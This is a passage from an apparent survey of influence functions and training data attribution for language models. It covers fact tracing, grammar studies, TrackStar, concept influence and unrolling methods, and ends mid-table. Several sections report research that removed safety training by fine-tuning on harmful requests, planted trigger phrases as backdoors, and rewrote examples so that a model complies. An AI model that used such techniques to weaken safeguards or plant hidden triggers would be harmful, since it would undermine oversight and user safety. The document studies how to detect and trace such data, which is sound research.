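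The effect also seemed to appear in facts models had learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

The agreement confirms that influence functions can reveal a surprising fact about how language models learn. The two groups used different models and methods, and the influence results covered pretrained models while Berglund and colleagues tested fine-tuning. The agreement doesn't confirm the scores or ranking of individual sequences. It is also weak evidence for the curvature approximation, because a plain product of gradients might have shown the same asymmetry.

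Nor does it show that influence functions can predict the results of a long training run. Schioppa and colleagues found them suitable for limited further training, and fine-tuning on a small dataset is close to that. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that models might learn to reverse facts through changes that their method can't capture. The best evidence against that possibility comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and found the same failure to reverse them.

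Later work showed that the effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a language model with a different training objective, was about 80% accurate on a reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed facts. These results fit the proposed mechanism, in which the effect depends on which words the model has to predict and which it only reads.

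### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models answer mathematical questions by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations. Each model got two of these tasks, both of which it could do with at least 80% accuracy.

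Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. Documents that supported the answer to one slope question tended to support the answers to others, even though the questions used different numbers. The correlation was clear in three of the four combinations of model and task. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign of procedural knowledge, meaning that the models learned how to do a calculation from texts that demonstrate it. In the larger model, texts that show how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code, appeared among the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions.

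But the worked answers to slope questions follow much the same template, and similar wording could produce similar gradients and therefore similar scores. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resemble the real ones but need no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation. The control is only partial, because their answers don't contain the same series of steps. Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the correlation to the format of the steps and most of it to the procedure.

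They also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

The top 500 is only one document in 10,000, so the scores are far better than chance at finding documents that state a fact. But for 45% to 70% of the factual questions, no document stating the fact ranked in the top 500. These cases can't all count as failures, because some of the answers may have been missing from the sample, and the larger model's questions were more obscure. The models also got half of the factual questions wrong, and there is no obvious reason why a document with the right answer would support a wrong one.

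Missing answers could also explain part of the result for reasoning. When Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample, they found lower-ranked documents containing the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps. The evidence that models don't retrieve available answers therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic questions.

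Ruis and colleagues discuss the rival explanation that the models rely on rare documents missing from the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They consider it unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, the correlations were strong and the control questions behaved differently. It also seems implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Still, they describe their results as evidence, not proof.

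Retraining without the top-ranked pretraining documents would have been a more direct test but would have taken far too much computation. The researchers did run such tests on fine-tuning data. In one, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, removed the examples that most supported its answers to 50 questions, and fine-tuned it again. The table gives the average accuracy on those questions over five runs.

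| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by gradient product | Chosen by influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing the influential examples lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points more than removing random ones. The plain gradient product did nearly as well, so much of this advantage didn't depend on the curvature. The experiment shows that influence scores can identify data that affects accuracy, even though the formula only predicts changes in the loss. The experiment doesn't test the ranking of pretraining documents that the conclusions about reasoning depend on.

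### Retraining without the influential sentences

Earlier work showed that language models can learn a grammatical rule even after researchers remove the sentences that directly illustrate it. The models must learn the rule from other sentences, but nobody knew which ones. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find those sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena, in models small enough to retrain from scratch.

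They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. To measure a model's grasp of a rule, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The margin m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The model gets the pair right if m is positive, but a count of right answers has no useful gradient, so they computed influence on a smooth loss:

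loss = −log [1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)]

This gives little weight to pairs that the model already gets right with confidence. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, while one with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05.

For each phenomenon, the researchers used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that illustrate it directly. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained the model. To limit noise, they kept the initial parameters and the data order the same. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

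Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences picked by a keyword search.

This is stronger evidence than a list of top sequences. A reader can often find a connection between such a list and the query after the fact, and the list doesn't show what the model would have learned without those texts. Dai and colleagues measured that directly and compared the results with control groups. They also tested the retrained models on sentence pairs they hadn't used to compute the scores, whereas Ruis and colleagues used the same questions to compute the scores and to test the models. Dai and colleagues also removed enough sentences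 at once for the effects to stand out from the noise of retraining.

The effects were also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those for a different phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. The method had therefore not simply picked sentences that help a model learn grammar in general.

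Many of the influential sentences shared part of the structure that defines the rule. For example, one rule requires "themselves" to match the subject of a sentence even when another noun is closer, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence for this rule, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", contains a reflexive pronoun but has no clause between the subject and the verb. Influential sentences met such partial conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

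For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that illustrate the rule directly, and this did less harm than removing the influential indirect ones. Because they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by influence, the result doesn't show that direct examples matter less in general.

The largest losses tended to occur on rules the models had barely learned. Before any removal, accuracy was 55% on one of these rules and 31% on another, when guessing would give 50%. In such cases the removal may have changed how the model treats the benchmark's sentence templates rather than its grasp of the rule. The test can't distinguish between the two, because its sentence pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used to compute the influence scores. Some better-learned rules also had large losses. On a rule about "only", the models scored 82% before removal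 and still lost 42 points more than after random removal.

The experiment supports the method's choice of a large group of sentences, but not the score of any one sentence. Dai and colleagues note that the scores don't necessarily predict how large an effect retraining will have. They also didn't compare influence functions with a plain gradient product, so the results don't show whether the curvature contributed. Validating the method took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU hours, for networks less than a tenth the size of the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied.

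## Whether the top-ranked examples are the relevant ones

Dai and colleagues tested influence scores by removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining. Most people who use attribution instead read the top-ranked examples and judge whether they relate to the query, which is quicker. This checks whether a training text is relevant, meaning that it states or supports the answer, rather than whether it has an effect, meaning that the model would answer differently without it.

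*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a training text that may have influenced an answer without supporting it. A model with eight billion parameters correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top-ranked training text was a biography of a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The biography may well have had an effect, because a model that has learned nothing about Shumye can still produce the right city if it links the name to Ethiopia. A text can also support an answer without influencing it when many texts state the same fact, since removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged.

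A method that estimates effects can therefore do badly at finding relevant texts even when its estimates are correct. Someone checking whether an answer is true needs relevant texts, but changing the answer by editing the training data requires finding the texts that affect it.

### Finding harmful examples

The most negative result for language models comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on harmless instructions mixed with 20 harmful requests, such as how to steal someone's identity, each paired with an answer that complied. This undid the models' safety training. Llama 2's rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful response, Li and colleagues then checked whether the training example a method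 ranked first was one of the 20.

They computed influence scores with LiSSA and with DataInf, a fast approximation designed for this kind of fine-tuning. They also tried a plain product of gradients, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on a training example with those on the query. The table gives the share of queries for which the top-ranked example was harmful.

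| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful data | Llama 2, 8% harmful data | Mistral, 50% harmful data | Mistral, 8% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

A random choice would be right 8% of the time in the harder setting, so LiSSA did far worse than chance on Llama 2, which random errors can't explain. It ranked a harmless example first for nearly every query, possibly because a few examples had very large gradients and the formulas that Li and colleagues give don't correct for gradient size.

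The success of representation similarity was also narrower than it appears from the table. For Mistral with 8% harmful data, the top-ranked example was nearly always harmful, but only 16% of the top 20 were, compared with 10% to 11% for the other methods.

Li and colleagues found the same gap when they checked whether the top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the query. For sentences labelled with one of five emotions, it did in 27% to 44% of cases with influence functions or gradient products, and in 88% to 92% with representation similarity. For ten types of arithmetic problem, it did in at least 94% of cases with every method. The researchers also planted trigger phrases that made a model answer harmful requests. With one trigger, the training example ranked first by influence functions or gradient products contained it 72% to 82% of the time. With five different triggers, this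 fell to between 16% and 43%.

### Replies to the negative result

One objection is that the labels show which examples resemble the query, not which ones affected the prediction. Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class as the query ought to be the most influential, which K and Søgaard had already warned against. The objection is weaker for the harmful data, because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left both models safe. The 20 harmful examples therefore did cause the behaviour as a group, and a method that almost never ranks one of them first has missed something about the cause.

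Li and colleagues also ran one test that didn't depend on labels, in which they fine-tuned new models on only the top-ranked examples from each method. For the emotion task and a grammar task, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. The test measures how useful a small set of examples is by itself, not the effect of removing it.

Another reply is that Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC and that they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. They suggest that with LoRA the Hessian has curvature in so few directions that damping makes its inverse nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. This would explain why LiSSA and the plain gradient product gave almost the same results.

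However, the argument holds only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. With damping of 0.1, the inverse of curvature plus damping is 10 along a flat direction but 0.91 along a direction with curvature 1. The training gradients lie mainly along the curved directions, so an accurate solver should usually give a different ranking from the plain product. If the rankings are the same, the damping may be too large, or LiSSA may have stopped too early.

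The paper also mistakenly describes the loss of a language model as strongly convex, and concludes that the influence formula applies directly. The loss is convex in the network's outputs, but that doesn't make it convex in the parameters, as the earlier example of a network with output θ² showed. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but it makes the failure look more surprising than it is.

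Li and colleagues' most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. In their experiments, fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmless data, although only the harmful data made it unsafe. But an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as the distance.

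Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, later used EK-FAC to identify harmful training data for models of similar size, also fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA alone therefore doesn't prevent the method from working. But half of their data was harmful, and the methods of Li and colleagues had also worked at that proportion. We still don't know whether a better solver would have helped when only 8% of the data was harmful.

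### Tracing a fact to its source

Fact tracing means finding the training texts that taught a model a fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) presented the first benchmark for it. To know where the model had learned a fact, the researchers looked for facts that a pretrained model, mT5, got wrong, fine-tuned it on sentences that included those facts, and kept the facts it then got right. They treated the sentences stating a fact as its correct sources.

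The Hessian required too much computation, so they tested TracIn, a method related to influence functions that adds up products of gradients from several points in training. They compared it with a similarity search on the model's activations and with BM25, a standard keyword search that resembles TF-IDF and does not use the model. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct source always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct source always comes second.

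BM25 scored 0.78, while TracIn scored at most 0.62 and the best combination of TracIn and activations scored 0.68. The comparison even favoured the attribution methods, because Akyürek and colleagues had tuned those methods' settings and each method only had to pick the sources out of a small set of candidates that always included them.

They offered two explanations. The model may have almost known some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case the new sentences taught it little and their gradients carried little information. The queries also shared many words with their sources, which helps a keyword search. To remove both problems, they invented 5,000 entities with several names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and trained the model on made-up facts about them. TracIn then scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Among the top ten results, 99.5% were correct for TracIn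 and 52% for BM25.

*FASTTRACK* (2024) supports the second explanation, because paraphrasing the queries sharply lowered BM25's precision and recall. It also describes a weakness of TracIn, which tended to return sentences with the same missing word as the query, probably because these produce similar gradients.

### How TrackStar works

Chang and colleagues took fact tracing from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage for each query. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of each passage into a shorter list of numbers:

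u(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z, θ) / √V]

V holds an estimate of the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser already keeps during training. Dividing the gradient by the square root of V stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score. P is a random matrix that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and R is a curvature estimate made from the compressed gradients. TrackStar applies R^(−1/2) to the compressed gradients of both the training passage and the query, scales each to length 1 and takes their dot product. This puts R⁻¹ where the influence formula has the inverse Hessian.

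After the last step, scaling, the score measures how closely a passage's gradient points in the query's direction, even if the gradient is tiny. Suppose the query's list is (1, 0), and two training passages have the lists (0.01, 0) and (3, 4). Their dot products with the query are 0.01 and 3, so the second passage has by far the larger estimated effect. After scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.6, so the first passage ranks higher.

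R is also unusual in being estimated mostly from the queries. When Chang and colleagues estimated it from training passages alone, the top results often just had wording similar to the query template, such as "is located in the following country". They therefore averaged that estimate with one made from the queries, giving the second 90% or 99% of the weight. This treats directions that the queries have in common as strongly curved, which reduces those directions' contribution to the score. As a result, a passage's score for one query depends on which other queries the researchers chose.

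### Texts that state a fact and texts that move the model

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts. To measure relevance, they used a second language model to judge whether a passage supported the fact. To measure effect, they trained the finished model for one step on each of the fact's top ten passages separately and averaged the changes in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of first supporting passage | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
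|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| Gradient product, scaled to length 1 | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that support a fact, but the passages TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. In a second test, Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where they already knew which sentences supported each fact. One training step on a supporting sentence raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Sentences that state a fact therefore affect the model less than TrackStar's choices do, and BM25's smaller effect isn't just a result of missing some supporting passages.

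The measure of effect favours gradient methods, because a product of gradients roughly predicts the immediate result of one training step. That result doesn't show how the model would have answered if it had never seen the passage. Even on this measure, the plain gradient product did badly. It often selected long, irrelevant passages with large gradients, which may also be what went wrong for Li and colleagues.

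The Wikipedia test also shows that small benchmarks can overstate how well a method works on a large corpus. TRAK, which Park and colleagues had tested on fact tracing, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distractors per query. It scored 0.001 when all 19.6 million sentences were candidates.

Many of TrackStar's top passages probably taught the model what kind of answer to expect. Although most didn't state the fact, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name. The share that stated the fact was highest, at nearly 40%, for facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages. Passages that stated the fact also ranked higher for larger models and later in training, which suggests that better models rely more on them.

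The scores also helped in studying mistakes. For 28.5% of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong, TrackStar found a passage supporting what the model said. Many of these answers were in fact correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the benchmark expected "comedian".

### Removing a property and looking for it

Even when a passage states a fact, the model may have learned it elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test for this. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence with that property from the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each of these queries, they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence were among those removed.

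They tested facts and four grammatical phenomena:

- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "herself".
- Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" and not "There are all cars".
- Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?".
- Words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

The table gives results for GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on grammar and almost zero on facts.

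| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Removed sentences in the top ten, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words needing a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
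| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Filtering worked as intended for three of the grammatical phenomena. For quantifiers after "there", the filtered model kept most of its ability, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences. Filtering also had little effect on factual knowledge, leaving only 52 usable facts for the first corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Removing sentences about one fact sometimes helped a model with another. For example, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital once Warsaw was gone as a competing answer.

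The figures for facts are well above chance, since the sentences about any one fact are a tiny share of the five million that Sindlinger and colleagues scored. But about seven of the top ten sentences didn't mention both entities. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences contained only one entity, and 19% contained both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

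For grammar, most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Unlike Dai and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove such sentences and retrain, so their test doesn't show whether these sentences affected the model.

K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar worked best for facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest. The curvature correction therefore helped here, whereas it had made little difference when Ruis and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples.

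The amount of training text mattered mainly for reflexives and made only a modest difference for the other phenomena. On reflexives, models trained on less text had considerably more of the removed sentences in their top ten. But the smallest model, trained on 68 million tokens, scored only 58.1% on them, and filtering raised this to 61.7%. It had hardly learned the rule, so the high number of removed sentences in its top ten is hard to interpret.

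BM25 found the removed sentences for reflexives every time, an easy task because it can search for the word "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else, including facts. The result for facts seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, but much of it is explained by how Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences. They used each sentence's score for the correct query minus its score for an incorrect version. For BM25, subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the shared words and leaves only "France". BM25 did much better when they ranked by the correct version alone.

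Influence functions needed the subtraction to find the relevant sentences for reflexives and for words like "anymore". Without it, the top-ranked sentences often resembled the query in other ways. Someone explaining a model's answer may not know whether the answer is right, or may not have a suitable wrong version to compare it with.

Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once and used different data orders for the full and filtered corpora, so some queries may have switched from right to wrong by chance. For those queries, the removed sentences wouldn't be the relevant examples.

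### Influence on a concept

A query's loss depends on every word in the response, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour someone wants to explain. Kowal and colleagues therefore measured influence on a concept. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction v in the model's activations at one layer. If a(q) lists the activations on the query, the strength of the concept is

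c(q) = vᵀ a(q)

Giving a training example z more weight should then change the strength of the concept in proportion to

−∇c(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The only new part is the gradient of c, which replaces the gradient of the query's loss. The minus sign remains because c measures the strength of a behaviour, whereas elsewhere a positive score means a lower loss.

One of their queries was about how to get revenge, and the model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions highlighted training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the version that used the concept highlighted data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

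Kowal and colleagues also tested the effect of the data they selected. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half ordinary and half flawed data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such flawed data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They then removed the most influential examples, retrained the models, and used another language model to score the answers for "evil". Removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions lowered the score, and removing those ranked highest by concept influence lowered it further. For insecure code, training on only the most influential examples made the score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset did.

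A simpler method measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, without computing gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while either kind of influence function took about 1,160 seconds. The simpler method worked well when the flawed data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistakes in mathematics.

The results were mixed on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept only a very small share of the data, but better when they kept more than 10%. The simple method did best overall. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and had an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

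### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests the influence formula's predictions about changing the weight of training examples, using four language models with one to seven billion parameters. The behaviour studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, the researchers took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most positive or most negative influence on this behaviour. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained the model with the data in the same order.

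Deleting or upweighting the top-ranked examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had strong effects. The model declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when they gave an answer. These changes were much larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the score of the seven-billion-parameter model on one safety benchmark, HarmBench, where higher means safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

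| Change to the examples | Examples that should strengthen refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighted | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Upweighting examples that should strengthen refusal lowered the score slightly. Deleting them lowered it less than deleting random examples did, while rewriting them to comply halved the score. Rewriting them to refuse made the model refuse many harmless requests too, and its score on a benchmark for this problem fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

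The influence formula does not predict the effect of rewriting a response, because the rewritten response has a different gradient. Rewriting the top-ranked examples still worked, which shows that the ranking finds examples relevant to the behaviour, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Another method selected examples by how strongly they activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting those was about as effective as rewriting the top-ranked examples at weakening the behaviour but much less effective at strengthening it, probably because many of the responses were already refusals.

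Chang and colleagues found the reverse. Their top passages often didn't state the fact but did affect the model. Different tests may partly explain this, since Chang and colleagues measured the effect of one extra training step on a finished model, while the researchers here repeated the whole fine-tuning run. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee also reported, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, that removing targeted examples before fine-tuning usually had very little effect on the behaviours they were trying to remove, which included bold formatting and presenting both sides of an issue.

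Kowal and colleagues got much larger effects from removing data, but the flawed half of their datasets was the main source of the behaviour. In ordinary fine-tuning data, many other examples may teach the same behaviour, or the model may already have learned it in pretraining. The ranking could then correctly identify the examples involved, even though removing them changes little.

### Whether the methods agree

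Attribution methods can rank the same training examples differently, so the choice of method matters. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets. The methods use gradients, the model's own activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that use the same source of information tended to agree at least partly, but methods that use different sources agreed little. This pattern was stable across base models and datasets.

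The comparison included the representation similarity that Li and colleagues had used to find harmful data. Its scores had little in common with gradient-based scores, so it isn't a way to approximate influence with less compute. Even ordinary influence and concept influence, which both use gradients and EK-FAC, had correlations with each other of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets.

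Schoenegger and Roth found almost no rank correlation between plain gradient products and Hessian-based influence scores. Yet, in an apparent contradiction, they could usually predict from the gradient products which of two random documents had the higher influence score. They conclude that two methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the ranking as a whole.

Gradient products and influence scores had an average rank correlation near zero, yet Schoenegger and Roth could predict well from one how the other would order a pair of examples. These results seem to conflict, because if two methods order 75% of random pairs the same way, their Kendall rank correlation is 0.5. The likely explanation is that Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate model for each query, which could learn to reverse the order. Exactly opposite rankings would then count as perfectly predictable. The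 results suggest that the two methods agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others. Someone who used gradient products in place of influence scores would then sometimes mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful ones.

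## Estimating influence by following the training run

The influence formula uses only the finished model, so it assigns zero influence to an email that taught a spam filter to recognise a fraud if the filter now fits that email perfectly. Unrolling avoids this by calculating how a change in the email's weight would have altered the parameters at each step of the training run. It doesn't assume that training finished or that the loss has a single minimum, but it needs a record of the run and usually more computation.

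### Differentiating through the steps

Write θₖ for the parameters after k steps and η for the step size, or learning rate. One step of gradient descent, with a little extra weight ε on the example z, is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η [∇R(θₖ) + ε ∇L(z, θₖ)]

Let rₖ be the rate at which θₖ changes with ε. Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives

rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ) rₖ − η ∇L(z, θₖ)

where Hₖ is the Hessian at θₖ. The last term is the example's new pull on the parameters, and the first is what remains of its earlier pulls. The initial parameters don't depend on the data, so r₀ = 0. When training uses small batches, the last term appears only in steps whose batch contains z.

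Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the earlier effect by 1 − ηλ. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5, each step preserves 95% of the effect. If the curvature is negative, the effect grows. With the same step size and a curvature of −5, the most negative value Schioppa and colleagues found in their ResNet, the effect would grow by half at every step and reach about 58 times its original size after ten steps.

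If the curvature and the example's gradient b stay constant, the pulls form a geometric series. After K steps they add up to −b times the factor

[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴷ] / λ

For positive curvature and small steps, (1 − ηλ)ᴷ approaches zero as K grows, which leaves −b/λ, the classical influence formula. LiSSA's recursion produces the same series but holds the parameters fixed at their final values, whereas unrolling follows them as they change.

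Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this factor behaves much like a damped inverse, 1/(λ + δ), with δ = 1/(ηK). The table compares the two for a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Factor, curvature 0.5 | Damped inverse, curvature 0.5 | Factor, curvature 0.01 | Damped inverse, curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
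| 100 | 1.99 | 1.67 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 63 | 50 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

After ten steps, the steep direction has reached 40% of its limit and the flat one only 1%. Stopping early therefore acts like damping, because it mainly reduces the contribution of flat directions. This also suggests a way to choose the damping constant, which the definition of the PBRF does not specify. For example, a damping of 0.001 corresponds to 10,000 steps of size 0.1.

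Unrolling can be more accurate than the classical formula when training is unfinished. In the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, ten steps of size 0.1 move the parameter from 0 to 2.61. Without the 10, and with the weights of the other numbers unchanged, the same steps move it to 1.08, so the true effect of removal is −1.52. Unrolling predicts −1.36, while the classical formula, applied at 2.61, predicts −1.85.

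### TracIn and SOURCE

Carrying rₖ forward requires a separate list, as long as the list of parameters, for every training example. It is usually better to work backwards from the query. Start with the query's gradient at the end of training and multiply it by (I − ηHₖ) for each step in reverse order. Call the result at step k + 1 vₖ₊₁. It measures how a small change in the parameters at that point would have affected the query's final loss. The influence score is then the sum, over all steps that used z, of

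η vₖ₊₁ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ)

One backward pass scores all the training examples for one query, but it needs the parameters from every training step. Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done this calculation exactly on a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

The simplest approximation is TracIn, which Akyürek and colleagues later used for fact tracing. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked instead how much the query's loss fell in each step that used the example. If each step uses a single example, these changes add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training. Influence scores, by contrast, add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe TracIn as treating the training set as fixed and following the change over time. They also note that training on one example at a time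 would be far too slow in practice.

To avoid measuring every step, Pruthi and colleagues approximate each fall in loss by η ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ) and add up these values over a few saved checkpoints. This replaces vₖ₊₁ in the sum above with the query's gradient at θₖ. TracIn therefore gives an example full credit for an early improvement even if later training would have produced it anyway. It does credit the fraud email, whose gradient was large at earlier checkpoints.

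Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by using it to find wrong labels in CIFAR-10. The first 20% of its ranking of training examples contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions, with both methods restricted to the network's last layer. They did not compare the scores with the results of retraining.

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximately accounts for the effect of later steps. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradient as constant within each. Each segment contributes a term like the factor in the table, and later segments shrink that term. If a later segment has 100 steps of size 0.1, 0.7% of an earlier effect survives along a direction with curvature 0.5, but 90% survives where the curvature is 0.01. Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC for the curvature. With a single segment,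 SOURCE is approximately the classical formula.

They tested it on a small perceptron trained on pictures of clothing, using the linear datamodeling score. They retrained the network ten times on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the outputs, which removes much of the noise from random seeds. "Unrolling without curvature" is an older method that sets every Hessian to zero.

| Method | Score from one training run | Scores averaged over ten runs |
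|---|---|---|
| Unrolling without curvature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
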